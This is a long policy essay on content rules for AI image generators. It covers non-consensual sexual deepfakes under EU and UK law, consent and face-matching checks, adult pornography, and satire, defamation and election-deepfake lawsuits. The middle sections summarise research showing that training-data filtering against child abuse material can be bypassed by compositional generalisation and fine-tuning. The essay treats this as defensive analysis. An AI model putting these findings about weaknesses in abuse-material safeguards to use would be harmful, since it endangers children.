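A duty to remove sexual images helps victims who know the images exist and can find them. It works less well against a generator that keeps producing more. At the rate Bloomberg reported, Grok would have posted about 320,000 further images before the first 48-hour deadline passed. In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures should help once a picture reaches a platform, but a provider can block it before then.

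British law also had a gap in February. Asking the standalone Grok service for a fake nude would soon be a crime, but the regulator had no power to investigate the service for making it. The newer offences on tools narrow this gap, and the EU's ban narrows it further by putting a duty on the provider of any system that could foreseeably make such pictures.

### The EU definition

The European Union bans AI systems from generating realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent.

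The person must be identifiable. This rule doesn't cover invented adults, though other rules on pornography may. The text doesn't require a visible face, so a distinctive tattoo might be enough.

The depiction must be realistic, meaning that the face, voice or body looks or sounds credible. The setting can be absurd and the body needn't match the person's real one, so a realistic nude of a neighbour on the moon would still qualify. Because voices count, a video's soundtrack alone could break the rule. The rule doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

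The regulation's preamble lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A partly nude picture that reveals none of these is outside the ban unless it shows sexually explicit activity.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the generation or alteration itself. Agreeing to pose for a nude photograph doesn't mean agreeing to let an AI model turn it into a sex scene. With consent, a clinic can use an AI system to show a patient the likely result of breast surgery. Doctors may also use such a system for diagnosis or treatment when a patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency. Virtual try-on tools for clothes are allowed too, either because they expose nothing on the list or because the shopper has consented.

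The ban also doesn't cover edits to an existing intimate picture that expose nothing more and leave any sexual activity unchanged, such as brightening the picture or replacing its background.

### Five borderline images

The Commission's guidelines are still in draft, so the answers below are readings of the text and a court might disagree.

| Image | Inside the EU ban? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
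| A colleague's holiday photograph, altered to put her in an opaque bikini | Probably not | It reveals no listed body part |
| An ink caricature of the prime minister as a naked emperor with a balloon-shaped body | No | The body is cartoonish |
| A photorealistic nude of the prime minister on a throne in the clouds | Yes, without consent | The person looks real, though the scene doesn't |
| A realistic nude with no head but with a real woman's well-known tattoo | Probably | People could identify her |
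| A former partner's real nude photograph, moved to a background of her office | Probably not | It exposes nothing more than before |

Bikini images are difficult to classify. Demand for them drove much of the Grok episode, but many of the images that AI Forensics counted would probably fall outside the ban that Europe later adopted. The ban might still cover an image if the bikini is small enough to expose the buttocks, or if a sexual pose counts as explicit activity. The law in England and Wales is somewhat wider because it counts an image of a person covered only by underwear as intimate, though it is less clear whether a bikini counts as underwear.

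A provider can refuse such edits without waiting for lawmakers. The colleague has not agreed to appear nearly naked, and a picture of her in a bikini may be enough for someone who wants to humiliate her. But a swimwear shop needs its fine-tuned model to make this kind of picture of shoppers who upload their own photographs. This is a good reason to refuse by default but approve the shop if it checks that shoppers are uploading photographs of themselves.

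As the two pictures of the prime minister show, a block on realistic nudes would still let a newspaper publish caricatures. The regulation's wording has no separate exemption for satire, so the photorealistic version would need the prime minister's consent even if the joke were obvious. The American law is more permissive here because its offence excludes matters of public concern. I think a fixed block should follow the European rule, because a cartoonist can make the same point with a drawing and a realistic nude can circulate without its caption.

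A rule based on exposure would miss the office background edit, which reveals no more of the woman's body but makes it easier for her colleagues to identify her. Other laws may apply if anyone shares the image. A general image service loses little by refusing to edit intimate photographs of real people, but a professional retouching service would need permission to edit them.

### Famous people and everyone else

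In the 4chan study by Cui and colleagues, requests for fakes of non-celebrities outnumbered requests for fakes of celebrities by nearly three to one. Videos made up 34% of the fakes, and non-celebrities appeared in 60% of the videos and 53% of the still images. A small group of producers kept the board going, and the busiest made 780 items.

Cui and colleagues also found thousands of shared fine-tuned models behind this activity. The sexual models that users shared overwhelmingly targeted famous women and were hard to remove from the internet permanently. Citing earlier work, they note that about 20 photographs are enough to train an adapter that reproduces a particular person. Many of the thousands of shared models teach a sexual act or style instead of depicting a named person.

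A hosting site that removes every adapter trained on an actress will therefore help her but do little for the neighbour, because someone can make a fake of the neighbour by uploading one photograph, without an adapter.

### Could proof of consent work?

A total block on sexual images of real people would also stop people from making such images of themselves. An alternative is to let people prove that they consent. The EU regulation's preamble calls for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted in systems built to make intimate material.

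A statement of consent from the user, like the one Sora required, doesn't do this. Such statements may deter some people and make it easier to ban those who lie, but they come from the person making the request, whom the provider has reason to doubt.

A stronger system would get consent directly from the person depicted. She would open her own account and record a short live video, and software would compare her face with the photographs. The service would then describe what it was going to make and ask her to approve it. It would keep a record of her approval and let her withdraw it. Approval for a lingerie portrait wouldn't extend to anything more explicit.

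This would stop most strangers and former partners, but it has two serious weaknesses. An abusive partner could stand beside the camera and force the person shown to agree, and software couldn't detect it. The records would also identify people who have agreed to sexual images of themselves and include their faces, so thieves could use them for blackmail. A clinic or a specialist adult service might accept the cost of guarding such records, but a picture-book publisher has no reason to hold them.

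### Could face matching work?

A provider could instead compare the face in each sexual picture with a list of people to protect. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability $f$, and the list holds $N$ faces. If the errors are independent, the chance that an invented face matches somebody on the list is

$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

If a face matcher wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, about 1% of invented faces would match someone on a list of 10,000 celebrities. With a million people on the list, 63% would. The provider could require a closer match, but it would then miss more of the people it meant to protect. To be on the list, private individuals would also have to submit photos of their faces before they had any reason to think somebody would target them.

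Matching works much better against the user's upload or an adapter's training pictures, because $N$ is then very small. Matching this way needs no permanent register of faces, and it protects people who aren't famous. But it can't identify the headless woman with the tattoo, and it will miss a celebrity whose face the base model can already generate from her name. A short celebrity list and a check for names in the prompt can catch many of these celebrity cases.

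### Refusing nude edits of uploaded photographs

The simplest rule is to refuse any edit that would make a person in an uploaded photograph nude or put them in a sexual scene. The provider doesn't have to identify anybody or judge consent, and users can't get an exception by saying the person agreed. The rule would stop the most common attack on private individuals.

The rule blocks some lawful pictures. A life model can't turn her own clothed photograph into a nude study for a painting, and a surgeon can't simulate the result of an operation. Checking uploaded photographs also misses images made with adapters. A customer could train an adapter on twenty clothed pictures of a colleague and then request a nude with a text prompt, without uploading a photograph that would trigger the rule.

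A hosted service's fixed block should cover realistic nude or sexual output whenever an upload, an adapter's training pictures or a name in the prompt points to a real person. The provider should apply the block everywhere the model can be used, including its own app. If a prompt describes undressing someone, the provider should treat a failure to identify a real person as inconclusive. It can exempt clinics and specialist services that get consent from the person depicted, but only for the approved purpose, and it should check them regularly.

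Under this rule, the medical school can still draw invented bodies, and the newspaper its naked emperor. The woman who wanted a portrait of herself would have to use an approved service or hire a photographer. That is a real inconvenience for her, but it is less harmful than letting her former husband use the model to make sexual images of her.

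## Should pornography of consenting or invented adults be blocked everywhere?

Once a provider has blocked sexual images of children and of real people who haven't agreed to them, the remaining pornography shows only adults who consented or don't exist. The simplest case is a user asking for an explicit picture of an invented adult couple, because nobody's consent needs proving. The picture harms nobody it shows, and in most of Europe and North America an adult can legally make it and view it at home.

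Many large image services still refuse to make pornography of consenting or invented adults for anyone. Some of their reasons are legal or commercial, but the most serious is that a model that has learned what adult sex looks like and what children look like may be able to combine the two into sexual images of children.

### Laws, age checks and payment companies

Pornography laws vary too much for one filter to match them all. American obscenity law relies partly on community standards, so a jury in one state may convict over a picture that a jury elsewhere would tolerate. Britain bans the possession of extreme pornography, including realistic scenes of life-threatening violence. China and Indonesia ban pornography altogether. For a provider that sells in all these places, blocking all pornography everywhere is simpler, but it could also block by country.

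Age checks are a newer burden. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. A general image service probably stays well under a third. Britain's age-check duty has no such minimum.

OpenAI ran into this problem with its plan to let ChatGPT offer erotica to verified adults, which it dropped in March 2026. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that investors and staff were worried about safety, and that the company's age-prediction software was wrong more than 10% of the time. If that error rate held for a million teenage users, the software would treat more than 100,000 of them as adults. The plan covered only text, and Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and sora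 video app in major pivot* reported that explicit pictures, audio and video would have stayed restricted. By September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

An unreliable age check is a good reason to keep pornography off a service that teenagers use, but a much weaker reason to keep it off a fine-tuned model whose customer checks every user's identity document. Document checks have the drawback of creating a record of who uses an adult service, but adults can decide whether to accept that.

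Payment companies and app stores can force a provider to restrict pornography even when no law requires it. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card payments after its processor objected to explicit AI content. Two months later the games shop itch.io hid all its adult titles from search under pressure from payment companies. Apple's App Store rules forbid overtly sexual or pornographic material.

A provider that depends on card payments or an iPhone app may have little choice but to block pornography. But its lost income isn't a harm caused by the images, so a provider that blocks them for this reason should say that the reason is commercial. It could also sell adult services through a separate website, using a payment company that accepts them, so that a dispute over pornography doesn't cut off service to other customers, such as a children's publisher.

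### Blond people with glasses

Researchers use proxies to study lawfully whether a model will combine adult sexual content with children. Kale and colleagues used hair colour and glasses. They trained small image models on 4,000 photographs of blond celebrities without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 photographs of people who wore glasses but weren't blond. The models produced pictures of blond people with glasses, although no training picture showed one.

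The models generated blond people with glasses more often when they were trained on more pictures of glasses. The share of output showing this combination rose from about 0.1% with 750 pictures to 1.5% with 1,000. A fifteenfold rise from a third more pictures suggests a threshold, which would help anyone cleaning a training set, because the combination would become rare once few enough pictures remained.

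However, that test measured how often the combination appeared when nobody was steering the model firmly towards it. In a second test, with black hair instead of blond, the researchers steered each picture towards both attributes. The combination appeared in 27% of the output when the training set had 250 pictures of glasses, and in 9% when it had 64. The change of hair colour makes the two tests hard to compare exactly, but an offender would steer the model, so the second test is the better guide to the risk.

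Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, came closer to the real problem. They used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse material because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child. They then tried to remove children from the training data, rather than sexual content, because "child" is easier to define.

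They first had to find the pictures that contained children, so they tested more than 20 automatic methods, which examined the pictures, the captions, or both. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures that contained a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that didn't. It left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in a training set of 2.3 million pictures, and about 519,000 in a second set with 34 million pictures of people's faces.

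The team trained models from scratch on the full and filtered sets and paid people to judge whether the outputs showed a child wearing glasses. They then worked out how many attempts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success.

With hand-written prompts, the number of attempts needed was 12 for the model trained on the smaller filtered set, meaning 22% to 24% of attempts succeeded, and 9 for the model trained on the larger set. An automated search for better prompts reduced these numbers to 9 and 7. Filtering made the task harder than it was on the unfiltered models and made the children look about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight, but a dozen attempts still take very little time.

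Fine-tuning undid most of this protection. After further training on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

Better detection would not have solved that problem. Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that appeared after the model's release and so could not have been in its training data. No prompt they tried produced the character. They then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, which taught it only the character. Because the model could already generate glasses, it produced Sprigatito wearing them in 87 of 100 attempts.

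These experiments show that models can combine things they have never seen together, and that a small amount left in the training data can be enough. They don't show how often a commercial model would produce abuse material. Glasses are a small object on a face, and most of the test pictures showed clothed people with visible faces. Nudity changes the whole body, which may be harder to combine with a child. But the test models were small by industry standards, and Creţu and colleagues expect larger training sets to make the combination easier.

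They also tested the filtering alone. On a hosted service, somebody who needs twelve attempts has to get past the provider's other checks each time, but a downloaded model has no other checks.

### The case for letting customers choose

Pornography is lawful expression in much of the world, and some of it is art. A publisher of erotic comics for adults may want a drawing tool for the same reasons as a publisher of thrillers. No provider has to serve that publisher, but if every large provider blocked pornography on every fine-tuned model, a lawful business would have to use worse tools than its competitors.

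The block also affects pictures that aren't pornographic. A sex education charity may need a diagram of how to put on a condom, and a hospital leaflet about checking for lumps has to show breasts. These pictures differ from pornography largely in their purpose, which is how Google's policy distinguishes them. But a filter can't detect why somebody wants a picture, so it has to rely mostly on what the picture shows.

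Adjustable settings don't always help. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the company's image service kept rejecting pictures as "sexual" even at its low moderation setting, while ChatGPT fulfilled similar requests. This is a single complaint, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Nudity filters also make more mistakes about some people than others. In 2023 the *Guardian* tested image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and found that they rated photographs of women as more sexually suggestive than comparable photographs of men. Microsoft's classifier gave a bare-chested man a "raciness" score below 22%, which rose to 97% when he put on a bra. That year the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of two Instagram posts about transgender healthcare by a transgender and non-binary couple.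 Meta's automated systems had repeatedly flagged the posts, which showed the couple bare-chested with their nipples covered.

The rules cause part of this bias. If a policy treats a woman's nipple as nudity and a man's as ordinary skin, the filter has to sort everyone by sex, and it will probably do worst with people who don't fit either category. The evidence comes from classifiers for photographs and social media posts, so the filters on image generators may be better or worse. But if the block applied to every fine-tuned model, no customer could correct such a bias.

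### What companies allow now

The main companies have made quite different choices.

| Company | Explicit pictures of invented adults | Who the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Banned | Everyone, including people who run its models on their own machines |
| OpenAI | Blocked | Users of its image tools |
| xAI | No general ban in its policy | Consumers, developers and businesses |
| Civitai | Depends partly on the base model's licence | Users of its image generator |

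Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, has the broadest ban. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids "content relating to sexual intercourse, sexual acts, or sexual violence". The policy has no exception for education, so on a literal reading it covers a textbook diagram of how conception happens. It doesn't mention simple nudity, so the medical school's anatomy drawings are probably acceptable.

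The company can't see what people make on their own computers, but it can influence the businesses that host its models. In July 2025, Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the site was removing Stability's core models from its image generator to comply with the ban. Civitai acknowledged that the change had frustrated its users. Stability's licence had changed what people could do on Civitai without any new law or change to the models.

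OpenAI's image tools block more sexual content than its written principles prohibit. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the only sexual content that the 2025 rules for OpenAI's models prohibited outright was content involving minors, and erotica was acceptable in suitable contexts.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test using prompts the company wrote to produce forbidden pictures. Of the sexual prompts, the main version blocked 89.1%, turned 10.4% into harmless pictures and let 0.52% through. The previous version let 2.07% through. The percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one failure compared with four, and OpenAI notes that the difference isn't statistically significant. Of the hateful prompts, 87.7% ended in a harmless picture, so a user whose request looks sexual is much more likely to get no picture than one whose request looks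 hateful. The test contained no innocent requests, such as one for a breast-health leaflet, so it doesn't measure how often the filter blocks them.

xAI began with a looser approach. Its Grok Imagine tool arrived in August 2025, and PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) quoted an employee who said its "spicy mode" could do nudity. The company announced limits on that mode after the scandal over undressed photographs, as Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported.

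The company's current rules, published under the name SpaceXSI as the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), have been in force since 14 August. They ban undressing real people, depicting people's likenesses pornographically and sexualising children. The clause on likenesses appears under privacy and publicity rights, which suggests it concerns real people. The policy has no general ban on explicit pictures of invented adults, though it requires users to obey local law. The filters may still block pictures that the policy allows.

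### Cleaning the training data or banning the output

The experiments with glasses are about what a model has learned, and blocking pornographic output doesn't change that. Someone who gets past the filter still has a model that can combine children with sexual content.

A large advantage of an output ban on all sexual pictures is that the service never has to judge how old the people in them are. A service that permits adult pornography relies on that judgement. In the larger of the two detection tests by Creţu and colleagues, the best method that used only the picture found 88% of the images containing children and wrongly flagged 11% of the images of adults. The test images included drawings and partly visible bodies, so an age check might do better on a clear picture of two people, but it would still make mistakes.

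Cleaning the training data changes the model itself. In *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in its image, video and audio training sets. A provider can do this by leaving out either kind of material, and the better choice depends on the customer.

The children's publisher needs a model that can draw children. If the provider gives it a base model trained on adult sexual content but no images of children, the publisher will add those images when it fine-tunes the model on its own illustrations. The new model may then be able to combine the two and produce abuse material, even though nobody has done anything wrong. The publisher therefore needs a base model trained without adult sexual content.

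The medical school, by contrast, needs adult nudity. If its base model can already depict children, training it on anatomy could create the same risk. A base model trained without images of children would suit most of the school's work, and the school could make its paediatric diagrams with a separate model that has a stricter filter.

Two base models cost more than one, and neither training set would be perfectly clean. Creţu and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 2 could still make explicit pictures although its developers had left out the images that scored highest for sexual content. Filtering can also affect how a model draws innocent subjects. When the researchers removed children from their training data, the models drew older-looking mothers, and one model had more trouble drawing playgrounds. An earlier team removed every picture of a person from its training set, and the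 resulting model couldn't draw people at all. Such a model is safe, but most customers would have little use for it.

A provider that can afford only one base model should leave adult sexual content out of its training data. The publisher and the newspaper would lose almost nothing, and the medical school could add the anatomy it needs under supervision. The provider could reasonably refuse to allow pornography on this model, because allowing it would mean teaching sexual content to a model that can already depict children.

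A provider with a separate adult base model has less reason to refuse pornography of adults. Explicit pictures of invented adults are legal in many countries and have no victim to protect from the customer, so they don't justify a fixed block on every model. The provider should block them by default and approve customers who verify that their users are adults. The fixed blocks on sexual images of children and of real people who haven't consented should still apply to every picture.

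However, if a customer has fine-tuned a model on pictures of children, as the publisher has, the provider should not let the customer switch off the block on pornography. The medical school shouldn't have to apply for permission to make pornography just to draw a labelled diagram of adult genitals. With a separate setting for non-sexual nudity, the provider could allow the diagram and keep pornography blocked on the anatomy model.

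## When does satire of a real person become defamation?

Most democracies let a newspaper cartoonist draw the prime minister as an oil company's puppet without consent, even if the cartoon is meant to make readers think less of the prime minister, but they don't let the newspaper invent a bribe and present it as news. A provider might want to block images of the invented bribe on every fine-tuned model and allow the puppet, but the difference between the two depends mostly on facts that aren't in the picture.

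### What makes a picture defamatory

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that is published to someone else and harms the identified person's reputation. In many cases the publisher must also have been at fault, for example by failing to check whether the statement was true. A picture counts as a statement if viewers would take a factual claim from it.

Suppose a user of the newspaper's model asks for a picture of the prime minister accepting an envelope of cash from an oil executive. The implied claim is false only if the prime minister never took the money, and a filter can't determine that from the picture. Courts sometimes can't determine it either, so they need a rule about which side has the burden of proof. In England, the publisher must prove that the claim is true. In the United States, a person who sues over a matter of public concern must generally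 prove that it is false.

The claim must also be one of fact. The puppet strings express an opinion about who influences the prime minister, since nobody thinks they are real. The envelope is more ambiguous because it could be shorthand for legal campaign donations or an allegation of a crime, and the caption may decide which.

A filter is better at detecting whether the picture shows an identifiable person, because it can look for a name in the prompt or compare faces. It will still miss a caricature that readers recognise only by the hair, or a shopkeeper known only to local people.

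A picture defames nobody until it is published, and its maker may never share it. When a host sends the picture to the user, a court might treat that as publication, but a user who asked for an invented scene knows that it is invented. A Georgia court used somewhat similar reasoning in 2025 when it rejected radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had generated a false accusation of embezzlement against Walters, but the journalist who received it didn't believe it.

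The harm depends on who sees the picture, and the fault on what the publisher knew. A provider sees the request and the picture but doesn't know whether it will go to a few friends or to every voter the day before an election.

### How the law protects satire

American law especially protects satire about public figures. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to other public figures.

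*Hustler v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a fake advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a famous preacher, seemed to describe drunken sex with his mother. Small print at the bottom called it a parody. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim, finding that nobody could reasonably take the ad as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, ruling that a public figure who sues over emotional distress from such a parody must still prove that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

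The Falwell parody was protected because nobody would believe it, but viewers might believe a realistic AI video. The video's maker knows that the scene never happened, so actual malice could be fairly easy to prove if viewers reasonably took the scene as fact. Whether they would depends largely on how the video looks and how its maker presents it.

English law has no actual-malice rule. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to someone's reputation. A publisher also has a defence of honest opinion if it can show that the statement was an opinion, that the statement indicated the basis for that opinion at least in general terms, and that an honest person could have held it on the facts at the time. If the oil company did give money to the prime minister's party, the puppet cartoon probably qualifies as honest opinion.

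The European Union has no common defamation law, so each member state applies its own, within limits that the European Court of Human Rights sets. That court accepts exaggeration as a normal part of satire, and in 2007 it ruled against Austria for banning a painting that put newspaper photographs of public figures' faces on naked painted bodies. EU law deals with parody mainly through copyright. In *Deckmyn* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice defined a parody as something that evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and expresses humour or mockery. This definition helps a cartoonist who borrows a film poster, but it doesn't settle whether the cartoon defames anyone.

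Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has also required anyone who makes a deepfake with AI for professional purposes to disclose that the content is artificial. If the work is evidently satirical, artistic or fictional, they can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil it. A satirical programme could therefore put the notice in its credits instead of over the image of the prime minister, if a court agreed that the satire was evident. The puppet cartoon probably needs no notice, because the Act's definition of a deepfake covers only content that would falsely appear authentic.

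Elsewhere, mockery itself can be a crime. In Thailand, anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, queen, heir or regent faces three to fifteen years in prison for each offence. In 2023 a Thai court jailed a man for two years for selling calendars with cartoons of yellow ducks that it said mocked the king. A provider that applied Thai law to every customer would have to block similar cartoons for British and American newspapers.

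### One bribe, four versions

The prime minister's bribe shows how the same accusation changes with its form.

In the first version, the cartoonist draws the prime minister staggering under a sack of money with an oil barrel printed on it. Readers know that cartoonists exaggerate, so the drawing will usually count as comment. But if the caption gives a date, a hotel and a sum, the newspaper is making a factual claim and needs evidence for it.

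The second version is a photorealistic still of the prime minister taking an envelope in a hotel corridor. It looks like a frame from a security camera, so somebody who sees it on its own may well conclude that the meeting happened. It might still be safe from a defamation claim if it were printed beside an obviously comic article.

The third version is a video in which a clone of the prime minister's voice promises the executive a pipeline, so the prime minister now seems to confess. The video could still be lawful satire if it is absurd enough or its maker clearly labels it.

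In the fourth version, someone crops off the label and posts the video again. A court in Minnesota has dealt with a similar case. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted a mock campaign advertisement with an AI clone of the voice of Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes the cloned voice as saying that Harris is the candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate". Kohls labelled the video as parody and added a notice that it contained edited or generated material. Elon Musk then shared it on X without disclosing either fact, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, shared Musk's post.

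Minnesota bans election deepfakes realistic enough to make a reasonable person believe that the events took place. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls's labelled videos fall outside this ban. Franson's unlabelled post of the same video arguably falls within it. The court pointed to evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting senator had believed the video was realistic.

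Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title but not in the video itself. They argued that the ban depends only on how realistic a video is and has no exception for accompanying text. On their reading, even a careful satirist could commit a crime, while the court's reading protects the satirist but may not protect people who share the video. An output filter can't help in either case, because the videos Kohls posted and Franson shared had the same frames and sound.

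Labels also disappear quickly. If each person shares the previous person's copy and one in ten drops the label, the label has about a 48% chance ($0.9^7$) of surviving seven shares.

### Election-deepfake laws in court

American states have tried to regulate these videos directly, and judges have rejected several of the laws.

| State | What the law does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Makes it a crime to share certain deepfakes before an election | In force; no ruling yet on whether it is constitutional |
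| California, AB 2839 | Lets people sue over deceptive election media; satire needs a disclaimer | Struck down in August 2025 |
| California, AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove deceptive election posts that users report | Blocked in August 2025; California has appealed |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Bans materially deceptive election media | Struck down in January 2026 |
| Montana | Requires disclaimers on negative AI-made political ads | Blocked in September 2026 for the people who sued |

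The Minnesota law applies if someone shares a deepfake without the depicted person's consent, knows or should know that it is fake, and intends to injure a candidate or influence an election's result. A candidate who breaks it can lose the nomination or the office. The law stayed in force because Franson waited more than 16 months before asking for an injunction. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page the lawyers have kept up to date, reports that the appeals court refused a rehearing and that the case is on hold while judges consider coordinating it with X's similar case. In December 2025, a judge rejected X's early request for a ruling because the company hadn't shown that the law could harm it, Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. In September 2026, the state asked the court to dismiss X's amended case for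 the same reason, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

California's AB 2839 produced the fullest ruling. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law punished deceptive media that could harm a candidate while allowing equally deceptive media that helped one. It also went well beyond defamation, covering content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm and counting damage to a candidate's electoral prospects as well as to reputation. Mendez noted that people whose reputations suffer can already sue under older laws.

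California argued that satirists needed only to add a disclaimer. Kohls's lawyers replied that the required text was too big to fit on his videos. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the judge found that such a notice would "kill the joke". The judge also faulted the state for being unable to say whether Kohls's video broke the law, a decision an automated filter would have to make in about a second.

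Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported the ruling before Mendez had explained it. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, says the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Both sides had filed briefs with the appeals court by March 2026. A company that generates pictures can't count on the same protection, because its own model helps create them.

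A judge in Hawaii found that the state's law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech (The Washington Times, 2026).

The Montana case began when two state lawmakers running in 2026 Republican primaries complained about attack mailers that showed them waving a pride flag and wearing a pronoun button (Drew, *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*). The group behind the mailers sued to overturn the law. In August the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and announced that three complaints would end, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). The institute represents the group, but KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* quotes the regulator giving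 the same reason, that satire needed no disclaimer.

A month later, a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing the law against the group and the former legislator who runs it (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026). The judge found the law likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026).

The mailers are a hard case for any filter. A voter might take the picture with the pride flag as a joke about a politician who is too moderate for the party, or as a photograph of a real event. The flag and the button are also harmless objects, and the picture damages the candidate only because of what some primary voters think of those objects.

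Falsity was even harder to judge in another attack ad. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released a video of Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, saying that every day of a government shutdown "gets better for us". Schumer had said this to a reporter, but no camera had recorded it, so the committee used AI to make footage of him saying it.

These state laws mainly cover the people who publish deepfakes and the platforms that host them, and they put no clear duty on the company whose model made them. Shapanka points out in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections and the states don't agree, so AI developers have to work with rules written for other problems. A private company is still free to refuse to make political deepfakes. But if several states with lawyers and legislative hearings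 couldn't write a definition that spared satire, a provider should doubt that its own one-line policy will.

### Do viewers notice the joke, or the label?

People often see satire through their own politics. LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (*The Irony of Satire*, 2009) showed 332 people a clip of Stephen Colbert, a comedian who played a conservative television host. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to think he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. If viewers can misread a comedian with a studio audience, a realistic clip on a phone will fool some of them too. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken satirical videos by Kohls and the Babylon Bee, a satire site, for real ones.

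Clear labels can make viewers less likely to mistake satire for fact. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019), Garrett and Poulsen tested several warnings on false posts and found that a notice identifying the source as humour reduced belief more than warnings from fact-checkers or other users. That supports labels that say "satire", which are more informative than "made with AI" because an AI label could also apply to a touched-up holiday photograph or a fabricated image of someone taking a bribe.

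Viewers have to notice a label before it can inform them. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) found that fewer than one in ten people recognised a labelled online article as advertising. The experiment concerned advertisements, and a notice across a video may be easier to see than a line above an article.

Even viewers who realize a video is fake may still be influenced by it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched fake videos in which someone confessed to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging that person, including some who believed a warning that the video was fake. The prime minister's cloned voice is a similar case, though viewers may treat a politician's confession differently from a stranger's because they already have opinions about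 the politician.

Minnesota submitted an expert's declaration that more speech wouldn't be enough to counter deepfakes. The judge excluded the declaration because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented.

### Who controls a likeness?

Defamation law doesn't cover some of the strongest objections to AI videos of real people. In England and the United States, for example, nobody can sue for defaming the dead. When OpenAI launched Sora in September 2025, it required living people to opt in before others could use their likenesses, but it let users depict historical figures. Users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, OpenAI stopped these videos at the request of King's estate and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same.

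The rule for living people also failed at first. Videos appeared with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after Cranston and the actors' union complained.

Letting an estate veto AI images and videos of a dead person protects the grieving family from strangers' jokes. It would also let a dictator's children block mockery of the dictator, so a provider should end the veto a few years after the death and exempt political satire from it.

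In 2025 the Danish government proposed giving everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice, lasting until 50 years after their death. A person could demand the removal of an imitation without proving damage to their reputation, which would help private individuals who are embarrassed but not defamed by a fake. The proposal exempted satire and parody, so somebody would still have to decide whether a particular video was satirical. A court or a platform could decide after seeing how people had used the video, but a provider would have to decide beforehand.

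### Five policies for real people

A provider has several ways to limit pictures of real people who aren't naked.

| Policy | Whom it helps most | What the newspaper loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all real people | Anyone the filter can identify | Almost everything | Also blocks biographies and history lessons |
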